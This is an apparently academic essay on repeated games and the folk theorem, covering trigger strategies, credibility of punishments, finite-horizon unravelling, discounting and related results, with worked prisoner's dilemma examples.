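The theorem must cover the whole hull, including points that no repeating cycle can reach. Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook counts a payoff vector as feasible only if its weights are rational numbers, and one proposition in the first printing wrongly implied that every equilibrium payoff is of this kind. *Corrections and updates for first printing* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2024) allows any weights in that proposition. In the prisoner's dilemma, trigger strategies can sustain the never-repeating schedule that gives each player an average of about 2.243, although no rational weights produce that average.

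### From cooperation to exploitation

Suppose the schedule in the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to cooperate every day, so that they each get 4 a day. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 4 that day, but the partner defects from the next day on, and the player then gets at most 1 a day. The one-day gain has no effect on the long-run average, while the punishment lowers that average from 4 to at most 1.

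Trigger strategies protect unfair schedules equally well. In every ten days, let player 1 defect alone on the first seven and let both cooperate on the last three. Their averages are

player 1: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7

player 2: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

Player 2 gets nothing on most days and could get 1 on each of them by defecting. But player 1 would then defect forever, leaving player 2 with an average of 1 instead of 1.2. If player 2 defected on day 1, player 2 would have 7 points instead of none by day 7, and would still be ahead on day 37, by 37 points to 36. After that, player 2 would be behind for good. Player 1 has even less reason to leave the schedule, since doing so would lower player 1's average from 4.7 to 1.

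The equilibrium payoffs (x, y) are all the feasible pairs with x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1. They form a quadrilateral with corners at (1, 1), (4.75, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 4.75), which covers three quarters of the hull's area. In the stage game, (1, 1) is the only equilibrium payoff. The region excludes constant exploitation, which would pay 5 and 0, because the victim could do better by defecting. It includes wasteful arrangements, such as both players cooperating on one day in ten and defecting on the other nine, which pays each 1.3 on average. A player who cooperated on one of those nine days would lose 1 that day, and the partner would respond by defecting forever.

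Memory has this effect only on players who will play again. An exercise in *A Course in Game Theory* replaces player 2 with an endless series of newcomers, each of whom knows the whole history but plays for only one day. In the prisoner's dilemma every newcomer defects, so player 1's average payoff cannot exceed 1. The result changes if a newcomer who defects while player 1 cooperates gets 0. A newcomer who expects player 1 to cooperate then prefers to cooperate too, but player 1 still has a reason to defect. Later newcomers can deter this by defecting once player 1 has defected, and with Aumann's payoffs player 1 can then average any rational number from 1 to 4.

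### When punishing is costly

In a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, no player gains by leaving the path the players actually follow, but the threats that keep them on it may be ones they would not want to carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those that would never occur if everyone kept to the plan.

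In the prisoner's dilemma, the trigger strategy for constant cooperation passes this test if both players defect forever after a breach, because each is then making the best reply to the other. In other games, punishing forever may not be a best reply. The following game adapts an example from *A Course in Game Theory*, replacing its 5 with a 6.

| | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 3 | 1, 6 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

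Player 1, who chooses the row, always does better with A than with D. Player 2 does better with D when player 1 plays A, so the only equilibrium of a single play is row A with column D. Each player can hold the other's payoff to 1 by playing D, so both minmax values are 1. (A, A) gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 3. Both are above the minmax values, so by the folk theorem the players can sustain (A, A) every day in equilibrium.

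Player 2 gains 3 by leaving (A, A) for a day. Under the trigger strategy, player 1 would respond by playing row D forever, which would cut player 2's average from 3 to 1. But player 1 would then receive 0 every day, and could get at least 1 a day by returning to row A. If player 2 did deviate, player 1 would therefore have a strong reason to abandon the punishment, even under the limit of means. The strategies are a Nash equilibrium but not subgame-perfect.

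In the mid-1970s Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, showed that punishments do not have to last forever. Rubinstein recounts in *Equilibrium in Supergames* (1994) that he found the result for his master's thesis. In *Long-term competition* (1994), Aumann and Shapley had in mind long rivalries between nations, in which the possible actions and their consequences stay much the same from year to year.

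In the example, suppose that whenever player 2 deviates from (A, A), both players play D for two days and then return to (A, A). Player 2 gets 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 over the three days instead of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, and would average only 8/3, or about 2.67, by deviating again after each punishment. One day of punishment would be too short, because player 2 could then average (6 + 1)/2 = 3½ by deviating repeatedly, which is better than the 3 from (A, A).

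Player 1 gets 0 on each of the two days of punishment and could get 1 by playing A instead, so skipping the whole punishment would gain 2 points. But play returns to (A, A) either way, so player 1's long-run average is 2 with or without those points. After any history, neither player can raise their average by deviating, so the strategies are subgame-perfect.

The same construction works for any cycle whose average payoffs are strictly above the players' minmax values. Suppose that the cycle lasts c days, and let g be the most that any player can gain in one day by leaving any action profile. If player i departs, the others wait until the cycle ends, punish i for m days and start the cycle again. Player i can gain at most c × g before the punishment begins, so it is long enough if

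c × g + m × vᵢ ≤ m × wᵢ, or m ≥ c × g / (wᵢ − vᵢ).

For constant cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, c and g are both 1 and wᵢ − vᵢ is 3, so one day of punishment is enough. On the lopsided ten-day schedule, player 2 has only 0.2 a day to lose, and the formula gives 50 days. Players ignore departures during a punishment, because play returns to the cycle whatever happens and the average after every history is w.

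If wᵢ equals vᵢ, no fixed length of punishment is enough, because player i gets as much during the punishment as during the cycle. Sorin handles this case by having the others punish a departure on day n until the offender's average is within 1/n of the agreed one. Because this margin shrinks as n grows, even an endless series of departures brings no gain in the limit. Subgame-perfect equilibria therefore give the same set of payoffs as Nash equilibria.

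### Is the threat credible, or does its cost just not count?

Sorin sums up the logic of these strategies as "it does not harm to punish". The threat is formally credible because player 1 loses nothing in the long run by carrying it out. But player 1 gains nothing either, and so may have no reason to punish.

In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) argues that a punisher needs a motive. In his example, Rowena can divide a sum evenly, so that she and Colin get 10 each, or greedily, so that she gets 100 and he gets 1. Colin can accept her division or cancel it, leaving both with nothing. If Rowena is greedy, Colin gives up his 1 by canceling. According to Aumann, he cancels because Rowena must otherwise divide greedily to punish him for failing to punish her. Aumann compares this with a driver who does not offer a policeman a bribe because he fears that the policeman would report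 the offer. The policeman does not take bribes because he fears that the driver would report him, and the driver would do so for fear of getting into trouble for keeping quiet.

Aumann calls this chain of punishments the central idea of the proof, but under the limit of means the proof works without it. In the earlier game, the strategies are subgame-perfect even though player 1 faces no penalty for sparing player 2. Two bad days don't change player 1's long-run average payoff, so player 1 gains nothing by avoiding them.

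This rule allows threats that would badly hurt the player who carries them out. Suppose row D gives player 1 −1,000 instead of 0. Player 1 now loses 2,002 points by punishing for two days instead of playing A, yet the same strategies remain subgame-perfect. Since the test treats this threat as no less credible than one that loses player 1 only 2 points, passing the test is little evidence that a real player would carry out either. The test does rule out a threat to play row D forever, because that would lower player 1's average. In general, it excludes any lasting loss to the punisher, however small, but allows a loss of any size that eventually ends.

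The same rule applies to the offence. If player 2 leaves (A, A) once, gains the extra 3 points and is then punished for two days, player 2's long-run average is still 3. A player who cares only about that average has a reason to avoid an endless series of breaches, but not a single one. The punishment leaves player 2 worse off after a single breach only if player 2 counts individual days. But if player 2 counts them, it is hard to see why player 1 should not, and player 1 would then rather have 1 and 1 than 0 and 0.

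Very patient people do accept small losses to preserve a valuable arrangement when failing to punish would put it at risk, so one might defend the limit of means as a model of great patience. With these strategies, however, failing to punish puts nothing at risk, because player 2 ignores player 1's failure and both return to (A, A) on schedule. Player 1 therefore gains nothing by accepting even a small loss to punish.

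The objection is therefore sound, but it counts against the strategies more than against the payoffs. *A Course in Game Theory* shows that the two-day plan fails when single days matter, as they do under discounting or the overtaking criterion. It also shows that the plan can be repaired by having player 2 punish player 1 for failing to punish. The players can still sustain (A, A), and player 1 now has a reason to carry out the threat.

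Cavounidis and colleagues object to all undiscounted criteria because, under them, delay does not reduce a payoff's value. They study strategies that remain optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, which gives weight to each day's payoff without requiring an exact discount rate. The two-day plan fails this test, since player 1 would rather spare player 2 at any discount factor below 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection after a breach of cooperation passes. With Aumann's payoffs, it deters defection at every discount factor from ¼ upwards, and mutual defection is an equilibrium of the stage game.

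### Arrangements that no group would leave

The folk theorem covers only deviations by single players. In his earlier theory, Aumann also required steady states to withstand groups whose members might all gain by deviating together. He called such equilibria strong. In the stage game, he called a strategy profile acceptable if, for every group, the players outside it can prevent the members from all getting more than the profile gives them. In a theorem first published in 1959, he showed that the payoffs of strong equilibria in the supergame are exactly the acceptable payoffs of the stage game.

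Suppose first that a payoff vector x is not acceptable. Then there is a group that has, for each mixture the outsiders might use, some reply that gives every member more than x does, by at least a fixed margin. In the supergame, the members know the outsiders' strategies, so they can find the right reply every day. Each member then averages more than x gives them, so x does not come from a strong equilibrium.

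Now suppose that x is acceptable. For every group, the outsiders have a mixture against which the members cannot all get more than x. If a group leaves the agreed path, the outsiders use this mixture against it every day. The members might hope to get round this by taking turns, with one gaining on odd days and another on even days. Aumann's proof rules this out. The payoffs that a group can reach against a fixed mixture form a convex set, since its members can randomise jointly, so taking turns gives them nothing that they could not already expect from a single play. More exactly, each member i has a weight pᵢ ≥ 0, with at least one weight above zero, such that

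sum over members i of pᵢ × yᵢ ≤ sum over members i of pᵢ × xᵢ

for every payoff vector y that the group can reach. The same inequality holds for long-run averages, and it would fail if every member averaged more than at x.

Under Aumann's original definition of a steady state, a single player in the prisoner's dilemma will not accept less than 1, and the pair will not accept payoffs that both could improve on. This leaves only the two outer edges of the hull, running from (4.75, 1) through (4, 4) to (1, 4.75). Constant cooperation is on these edges. So is the lopsided schedule with payoffs of 4.7 and 1.2, because player 2 cannot do better there without making player 1 worse off. Constant defection, the only equilibrium of the stage game, is not a steady state under this definition because both players would gain by moving to cooperation together.

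The definition is too strict for some games. Suppose three players vote on which of them should receive a prize of 1, and nobody gets it unless at least two agree. Any two players can vote together and use a random device, such as a coin, to share the prize in any proportion. Whatever the expected payoffs are, some pair receives at most two thirds in total, so both could gain by taking the whole prize and sharing it. No payoff vector is therefore acceptable, and the supergame has no strong equilibrium, although it has many Nash equilibria.

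Under the limit of means, requiring threats to be credible changes little even when groups can deviate together. Rubinstein's *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames* (1980) proves, for groups that cannot randomise jointly, that strong equilibria have the same payoffs whether or not they must also be perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection after a breach would fail the combined test, because the two players would gain by forgiving each other. One day of defection followed by renewed cooperation passes, since both players average 4 after every history. Rubinstein also gives an example in which perfection matters under the overtaking criterion. This supports the suspicion that perfection has so little effect under the limit of means because that criterion ignores the losses from punishing, which perfection is meant to test.

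Aumann sees these theorems as linking two branches of game theory. One assumes that courts will enforce whatever the players agree to, and the other assumes that players can rely only on each other's self-interest. Repetition can replace the courts because the threat of future punishment enforces agreements that nobody would keep in a single play.

### Does repetition prove too much?

All this helps explain cooperation, but it weakens the argument that repetition justifies equilibrium play in the stage game. Repeating a stage equilibrium every day is still an equilibrium when players remember, but the same reasoning equally supports outcomes that are not stage equilibria. Of three pairs who play the prisoner's dilemma for years, one might settle into constant defection, another into constant cooperation, and the third into a pattern where one player exploits the other. In each pair, neither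 player could gain by leaving the pattern, so having no reason to leave doesn't show that steady play is a stage equilibrium.

The two owners of mineral springs are in the same position. Each earns about 7.1 a day in the equilibrium of the single game, but either can drive the price to zero by producing 8, so every feasible division of profits in which neither makes a loss is an equilibrium payoff of the repeated game. They could earn 8 each, or nothing each, or one could earn 15 and the other 1. Knowing only that the owners had been rivals for many years and that neither wished to change course would not be enough to infer that they earned 7.1 each.

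Aumann summarizes the folk theorem as "Repetition Enables Cooperation". "Enables" is the right word because the theorem does not imply that cooperation will happen. He uses "cooperation" in a technical sense, calling an outcome cooperative if no player can guarantee a better one. By that definition, constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma is also cooperative.

*Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, raises the question of whether game theory loses all its predictive power here. It keeps some, since no equilibrium can give a player an average payoff below the minmax value, and in a zero-sum game the only equilibrium payoff is the value of the game. In other games the predictions are weak, and data do not help much. Rasmusen argues that perfect equilibrium places virtually no restrictions on what players do over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated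 game. Sorin remarks that the set of equilibrium payoffs seems too large and turns to subgame perfection to reduce it, but under the limit of means this requirement does not rule out any of those payoffs.

One response is that the theory was never meant to pick out an outcome. *A Course in Game Theory* argues that the theory's main achievement is to reveal the structure of behaviour, such as how long punishments must last and who must carry them out. *Repeated Games* similarly treats the agreed path as a social norm that the threat of punishment upholds. This is a fair account of why the folk theorem is useful, but it gives up on the original task, because a theory of norms explains why people keep to whatever they have settled on, which may not be a stage equilibrium.

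### Selection and simplicity

Another response is to keep the repeated game and add a principle for choosing among its equilibria, most obviously efficiency. Players who can talk, or who have had a long time to experiment, might avoid an equilibrium if another is better for both. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves the same two edges as Aumann's theorem, or only (4, 4) if the players also insist on equal payoffs. But efficiency also rules out the stage equilibrium that repetition was supposed to justify.

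Repetition can narrow the possible outcomes more when the players' interests coincide. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, study two-player games in which one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. They assume that the game is repeated many times and that each player assigns a small probability to the other following some fixed strategy that depends only on the recent past. The repeated game then has an equilibrium in pure strategies, and every such equilibrium gives both players close to the best payoffs. The stag hunt is one of these games, since hunting the deer together gives each hunter 2 and no other outcome gives either hunter as much. Repetition with a little doubt about the partner therefore favours the stage equilibrium in which both hunt the deer, while the argument from stationary play could not favour either equilibrium.

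This success is limited to games in which one pair of payoffs is best for both players. The actions that produce those payoffs are always a stage equilibrium, because neither player can gain by deviating, so the conflict between the stage game and the repeated game never arises. Aumann and Sorin's theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where the best result for one player is the worst for the other and the conflict does arise.

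Restricting players to simple strategies looks like a more promising way to defend the original argument. With the simplest strategies, players ignore the past and do the same thing every day. If players use only these, the equilibria of the repeated game are exactly those of the stage game. Someone might argue that ordinary people follow such habits and never think of elaborate punishment schemes.

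But the strategies that sustain cooperation are fairly simple. *A Course in Game Theory* describes strategies as machines that move between internal states. Always defecting needs one state. Cooperating until somebody defects, then defecting forever, needs two, one for each action. The lopsided ten-day schedule with permanent punishment needs eleven if a player uses one for each day of the cycle and one for the punishment. A preference for simple rules might therefore count against intricate forms of exploitation, but it would have to be extreme to rule out plain cooperation.

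Short memories do not restore the stage equilibrium either. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall* proves that when players observe each other's actions perfectly, a folk theorem still holds for strategies that depend on only a limited number of past days, even if each player must strictly prefer to keep to the plan. Reducing a player's payoff for every extra state in their strategy might have more effect, since a player who never has to punish could gain by dropping the threat. Without such a reduction, the case for the stage equilibrium needs players who do not react to the past at all, and two people who meet every day and remember each other have good reason to react.

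## Is an enormous number of days the same as infinitely many?

No real game goes on forever, so theorems about infinite repetition are useful only if they hold, at least roughly, for games that last a very long time. The prisoner's dilemma seems to be a counterexample. Two players can each average 4 by threatening permanent defection if play never ends, but if both know that play stops after T days, every Nash equilibrium gives each of them exactly 1 a day, however large T is.

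### A known last day

To prove this, suppose that someone sometimes cooperates in a Nash equilibrium of the T-day game. Let m be the last day on which this can happen when both players follow their strategies, and suppose that player 1 might cooperate then. Both players defect after day m, so if player 1 cooperates on day m, he gets 1 on each later day. If he instead defected from day m onward, he would gain 1 point on day m, since defecting always gives 1 point more than cooperating, and he would still get at least 1 on each later day, since defecting never gives less. This deviation raises his payoff, so the strategies were not an equilibrium. The same argument applies to player 2. Therefore nobody ever cooperates in equilibrium, and both players average 1 for every T.

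The proof covers even threats that nobody would want to carry out. The harshest punishment still leaves a player with the minmax value of 1 a day, and the player would get no more than that after day m anyway, so the punishment can't lower their payoff.

Sorin proves the same for every stage game whose only equilibrium payoffs are the players' minmax values. The game does not need an action that is best whatever the other player does, as one of his examples shows:

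| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The one-shot game has only one equilibrium, which is mixed and gives the players payoffs of ⅔ and ½. If the game is repeated forever, they can average 0.8 and 0.6 by playing Top and Left on 40 per cent of the days and Top and Right on the rest. If the game has a known last day, however distant, every equilibrium gives them average payoffs of ⅔ and ½.

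The unravelling can be avoided if a stage equilibrium pays a player more than that player's minmax value. In the earlier game where punishing player 2 also hurts player 1, the only stage equilibrium gives player 2 a payoff of 6, while player 2's minmax value is 1. The players can use (A, A), which pays 2 and 3, on every day but the last, and the stage equilibrium on the last day. Player 1 threatens to play row D until the end if player 2 deviates from (A, A) before the last day. Deviating on the second-to-last day would give player 2 a total of 6 + 1 instead of 3 + 6. These strategies are a Nash equilibrium, but they are not subgame-perfect, because player 1 would not want to carry out the threat. When the stage game has only one equilibrium, requiring subgame perfection always brings the unravelling back.

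A known last day thus seems to support the claim that long repetition leads to equilibrium play, even between players who remember everything. But the argument depends on players pursuing tiny gains. A player who cooperates for 9,999 days and defects on the 10,000th raises his average payoff by only 0.0001. Neyman points out that even correlated equilibria allow only constant defection, whereas people in experiments cooperate to some extent, as Dresher and Flood's two subjects did.

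### Ignoring small gains

In 1980 the economist Roy Radner proposed letting players ignore small gains. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can raise their average payoff by more than ε. If both players use the trigger strategy for constant cooperation over T days, a player gains most by defecting only on the last day, which adds 1/T to their average. Constant cooperation is therefore an ε-equilibrium whenever T is at least 1/ε.

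On the last day, a gain of one point is not small, because it raises the payoff for the rest of the game from 4 to 5. In Sorin's version of the result, players therefore average gains over the days that remain. They cooperate until the last N days, where N is at least 1/ε, and then defect. If ε is 0.01 and N is 100, no deviation ever raises the average over the remaining days by more than 0.01. In a game of 10,000 days, each player still averages 3.97.

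Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, discuss another worry, that a gain can be small on average but large in total. This matters little in the prisoner's dilemma, where the total gain never exceeds 1 point however long the game lasts. The paper also presents a theorem by Chou and Geanakoplos for games in which players can adjust their actions continuously. If such a game has an inefficient equilibrium, players who ignore total gains below a fixed amount, however small, can reach nearly all the payoffs that infinite repetition allows.

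When the owners of the mineral springs know which day is the last, their only subgame-perfect equilibrium is to produce 8/3 each every day and earn about 7.1 each per day. Suppose they ignore total gains of up to 0.0225. Each can then produce 0.1 less than 8/3 on the last day, which raises each owner's profit by about 0.25, while the best deviation gains only 0.0225. The prospect of losing that 0.25 allows them to cut output by 0.33 on the day before, and by about 0.64 on the day before that. On all earlier days they can cut it by the full ⅔, to 2 each, and earn 8 each.

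### Threats near the end

Players who never ignore a gain can still cooperate if the stage game has several equilibria. Suppose each prisoner has a third action, X. If both choose X, each gets 3, and if only one does, both get 0. Then joint defection and joint X are both equilibria of the stage game. Over two days, the players can cooperate on day 1 and choose X on day 2, while threatening to defect on day 2 if anyone defects on day 1. A player who defects on day 1 gains 1 that day and loses 2 the next. The threat is credible because joint defection is an equilibrium of the last day. Over T days, they can cooperate on every day but the last.

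Benoît and Krishna proved the general theorem in 1985. If each player has two stage equilibria that pay that player different amounts, the subgame-perfect equilibria of long finite games approach nearly all feasible, individually rational payoffs, provided that the players' interests do not coincide too closely. Their later synthesis treats every repeated game as a finite game followed by an "end-game". The analysis depends on whether the end-game contains a large enough threat for earlier play to build on. They exclude the limit of means because, under that criterion, the end-game would completely outweigh all earlier play.

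A little doubt about the partner also creates a threat. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, suppose that each player may, with small probability, be committed to a particular strategy. Say that each prisoner sees a 1 per cent chance that the other is committed to cooperating until someone defects. With v days left, a prisoner who defects gets at most 5 + (v − 1). One who cooperates until the other defects gets at least

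0.01 × 4v + 0.99 × (v − 1),

which is more once v is 167 or higher. So a game of 10,000 days has an equilibrium in which both cooperate for at least the first 9,834.

Fudenberg and Maskin choose other commitments and reach nearly every payoff that the infinite game allows. They suggest that one might judge an outcome by how plausible the commitment behind it is. Benoît and Krishna reply that a single kind of irrationality can support all the outcomes, and that it need appear only towards the end, so "senility" describes it better.

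Players may also be fully rational and know how long the game lasts, but not know everything about what the other knows. Sorin describes an example of this that Neyman constructed in 1989. Suppose that both players know the game lasts n days, both know that both know it, and so on through k further levels. They must then defect on the last k + 1 days. In Neyman's example they cooperate on all the earlier days, because at some higher level a player allows for the possibility that someone expects a longer game, in which cooperating is still worthwhile. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, they cooperate on 989 days.

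### When every point counts

The limit of means avoids unravelling by removing the last day, but it also makes the payoff of every single day irrelevant. The overtaking criterion, which compares running totals, removes only the last day. It ranks stream x above stream y if

lower limit of [(x₁ − y₁) + (x₂ − y₂) + … + (x_T − y_T)] > 0.

A player who compares running totals would still wait a million days to get 1.001 points a day rather than take 1 point a day from the start, because the higher stream's total eventually overtakes the other. But the player would refuse to wait for a stream of only 1 point a day, because its total would stay a million points behind forever.

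The choice between the limit of means and overtaking changes which arrangements are equilibria. Suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma follow a four-day cycle in which both cooperate on the first day and player 1 defects alone on the other three. Player 2 averages exactly 1, the minmax value, which is also what she would average under permanent defection. She therefore gains nothing by deviating, and the trigger strategies are an equilibrium under the limit of means. Under overtaking, she does better to defect on day 1. Her running total over the first five days is then 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 instead of 4, 4, 4, 4, 8, and it stays ahead on every later day.

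Finite costs also count for the player who has to punish, so in the costly-punishment game player 2 must punish player 1 for skipping the two days of (D, D). Suppose player 2 does this with four days of column D, to which player 1's best reply is A, for a payoff of 1 a day. Over five days, carrying out the punishment gives player 1

0 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 6,

and skipping it gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. The chain of threats ends there, because row A with column D is the stage equilibrium and player 2 gets 6 a day from it.

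Rubinstein's 1979 theorem extends the perfect folk theorem to the overtaking criterion, for payoffs strictly above the minmax values. As Fudenberg and Maskin explain the proof, players punish an offender just long enough to cancel the gain from the offense. They also punish anyone who fails to carry out that punishment, anyone who fails to punish that failure, and so on.

They give a game in which the punishments keep growing. Each player gets 1 if both choose C and −1 if both choose D. If only one chooses D, that player gets −2 and the other gets 0. Choosing D holds the other player to the minmax value of 0, but it hurts the punisher more than the offender. If the players aim for an average of 0.1 each, it takes about 10 days of punishment to cancel a one-point gain. The punisher gets −2 on each of those days, so the punishment for refusing to punish must last about 220 days. The punishment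 for refusing to carry that one out must last about 4,600 days, and so on, which is possible because the game never ends.

### Discounting and its limit

With discounting, even an endless punishment has limited force. If δ is the discount factor, the normalised value of a stream is

(1 − δ)(x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ makes the weights add up to 1, so a steady 4 a day is worth 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against the trigger strategy for cooperation gets 5 once and 1 a day afterwards, which is worth 5(1 − δ) + δ. This is at most 4 exactly when δ is at least ¼.

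δ can also stand for the probability that the game continues for another day, rather than for impatience. When δ = ¼, cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game lasts only 1⅓ days on average, but it is not an equilibrium in a game that is certain to end after a million days. Cooperation therefore depends more on there always being some chance of another day than on a large number of days.

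A schedule that is harsher on one player requires more patience. In the ten-day schedule where player 1 defects alone on seven days and both cooperate on three, player 2 is most tempted to defect on the tenth day, when she can gain an extra point just before seven days of earning nothing. The threat of permanent defection deters her only if δ is at least about 0.962, which corresponds to an expected game length of about 26 days.

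If a stream has a limit of means L, its discounted value tends to L as δ approaches 1. To see why, rewrite the discounted value in terms of the averages A_T:

(1 − δ)²(A₁ + 2δA₂ + 3δ²A₃ + …).

These weights also add up to 1. As δ approaches 1, the total weight on any fixed number of early averages shrinks to 0, so almost all the weight falls on averages close to L.

When the average payoff never settles, the discounted value may not settle either, but it can vary much less. For the doubling blocks, the average swings between ⅓ and ⅔, while the discounted value moves only between about 0.497 and 0.503 as δ approaches 1.

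No discount factor δ is high enough to make delay unimportant for every stream of payoffs. A million days of nothing followed by 1 a day is worth δ^1,000,000, which is practically 0 at δ = 0.99 and about 0.37 at δ = 0.999999. This value tends to 1 as δ approaches 1, but for any given δ below 1, a long enough delay would make the stream nearly worthless.

Rubinstein's growing punishments have the same limit. At δ = 0.99, losing 0.1 points a day forever is equivalent to losing about 10 points today, but a player who punishes for 10 days loses about 20. A higher δ allows a few more levels of threat before the same problem returns.

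Fudenberg and Maskin solve this problem for two players by having them minmax each other after any deviation. In their example, both choose D for a fixed number of days and then return to the agreed path. The punisher gets −1 a day instead of −2, and if either player stops choosing D early, the punishment restarts. Every feasible payoff pair strictly above the minmax values can then be achieved in a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is close enough to 1.

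With three players the result can fail. Suppose each chooses one of two actions, and all three get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The minmax value is 0, and under the limit of means they can average anything from 0 to 1 in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Under discounting they cannot average less than ¼. Whatever mixtures they use, some two players each give the same action a probability of at least ½, so the third can get at least ¼ by choosing it. Let w be the lowest payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Since a player who deviates for one day gets at least w afterwards,

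w ≥ (1 − δ) × ¼ + δw,

which gives w ≥ ¼. This holds at every δ below 1, so here the very patient player does not resemble the one who cares only about the limit.

Here, nobody can punish one player without punishing everyone. Fudenberg and Maskin rule this out with a condition called full dimensionality. With n players, the set of feasible payoffs must have n dimensions, which lets the group reward punishers without rewarding the offender. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, show that a weaker condition is enough, namely that no player's payoff always equals a constant plus a positive multiple of another player's.

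Payoffs at the minmax value can also cause a jump. In an example that Sorin takes from Forges, Mertens and Neyman, players 1 and 2 compete for 1 point a day as in matching pennies, and a spectator gets 1 point in one of the two outcomes where player 1 wins. Under the limit of means, the two players can alternate between that outcome and a win for player 2, which gives everyone an average of ½. Under discounting, neither player can expect more or less than ½ from the future, so no threat can deter them from taking a one-day gain. They therefore have to choose between their two actions with equal probability every day, and the spectator gets an average of ¼.

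Even an endless game can unravel under discounting. Benoît and Krishna let the discount factor fall from day to day towards ½. In their prisoner's dilemma, joint defection gives each player 0, joint cooperation gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets −3. Defecting on a partner who cooperates gains a player 3, but late in the game all future cooperation is worth only slightly more than 2. Cooperation is therefore impossible on late days, which makes it impossible on every earlier day too. If the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, the gain is only 2, and patient players can reach every feasible payoff above the minmax values.

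### One plan for every patient player

In a folk theorem with discounting, the strategies may change with δ. A stronger requirement is that a single plan work for all sufficiently long games, or for all sufficiently patient players. Uniform equilibrium applies this requirement to long finite games, where deviating from the plan may raise a player's average payoff only negligibly. The trigger strategy for cooperation meets this requirement, because deviating raises a player's average payoff over T days by at most 1/T.

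Some equilibria under the limit of means are not even approximate equilibria of long finite games. Suppose both players agree to cooperate, but if player 1 defects on day n, player 2 keeps cooperating until day 2n and then defects forever. Player 1's long-run average after a deviation is still 1, so he has no reason to defect in the infinite game. In any long finite game, however, he can start defecting halfway through and get 5 a day until the end, which raises his average by about ½ however long the game lasts. Uniform equilibrium rules out such slow punishments by requiring an equilibrium of the infinite game to also be an approximate equilibrium of long finite ones.

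Cavounidis and colleagues call a plan a Blackwell equilibrium if it stays optimal at every discount factor close enough to 1. The members of a firm or government can agree on such a plan even if some are more patient than others. In the costly-punishment game, the plan with two days of punishment and four days for failing to punish is a Blackwell equilibrium because it works at every discount factor from 0.85 upwards.

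The requirement restricts randomising, because a player who mixes two actions must be indifferent between them at every discount factor in some range. The difference between their payoffs is a power series in δ, and a power series that is zero over a whole range has only zero coefficients. So the two actions must have the same expected payoff today and on every later day. Cavounidis and colleagues give an example in which the punisher could hold player 1 to ½ only by mixing actions that give the punisher different payoffs today, so a Blackwell equilibrium cannot push player 1 below ¾. They prove a folk theorem, with minmax values adjusted for this restriction, for players who observe all past actions.

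Cooperation becomes much harder when each player sees only a private, noisy signal of what the other did. If the signals are independent given the actions, and neither player randomises, player 1 learns nothing from his signal about what player 2 has seen, and so nothing about whether player 2 is about to punish. He will let his behaviour depend on the signal only if he is indifferent, and he cannot be indifferent at every high discount factor. In a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, Cavounidis and colleagues prove that the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome is the stage equilibrium every day. This result comes closer than the others to the conclusion of the argument from steady play, because the players are patient, have memories and meet forever. But it depends on poor information, and on plans that do not rely on the exact discount factor.

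### A huge game with a last day

Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, change the number system instead. They use Petr Vopěnka's alternative set theory, in which some natural numbers are "huge", meaning larger than every finite number. A game with a huge number of days, τ, still has a last day. Two fractions are indiscernible if they differ by less than 1/i for every finite i, so 1/τ is indiscernible from 0. Their motivating example is a heap of a billion one-dollar bills, which nobody could tell from a heap with one more bill.

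This version of the limit of means treats two days as the same if they lie at indiscernible fractions of the whole game. A single day then has no noticeable weight, but a huge number of days can have a great deal. If both prisoners cooperate on the first k of τ days and defect on the rest, each averages 1 + 3k/τ. One more day of cooperation adds 3/τ, which is too little to notice, so each prisoner is indifferent between k days and k + 1. But τ such steps raise the average from 1 to 4.

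Sakahara and Sato call the missing property huge transitivity. A ranking has it if the first stream in a huge chain is at least as good as the last whenever each stream is at least as good as the next. Backward induction needs this property because it works through the days one at a time and then joins the steps. Their limit of means lacks it, so the argument against cooperation can fail even though the game has a last day. With trigger strategies, a prisoner who defects when a share f of the days remains lowers his average payoff by about 3f, while one who defects when only finitely many days remain gains nothing noticeable.

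They apply the idea to Reinhard Selten's chain store game, in which a chain faces a series of rivals, each in a different town. A rival that enters does well if the chain accommodates it and badly if the chain fights, but fighting also costs the chain money. Backward induction implies that every rival enters and the chain always accommodates. In the huge game, the chain can threaten to fight every time, and all the rivals stay out. As under the ordinary limit of means, the threat is credible only because one fight makes no noticeable difference to the chain's average payoff.

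The results depend heavily on how players add up their payoffs. Under a huge version of overtaking, a difference of a single point matters and the unravelling returns. If the stage game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, repeating it is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the huge game. If players instead use the simple sum of their payoffs, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma survives when joint cooperation gives each player 3, because all huge totals look alike. Cooperation disappears when Sakahara and Sato subtract 4 from every payoff. This makes the simple sum hard to defend, since the subtraction doesn't change how the outcomes compare.

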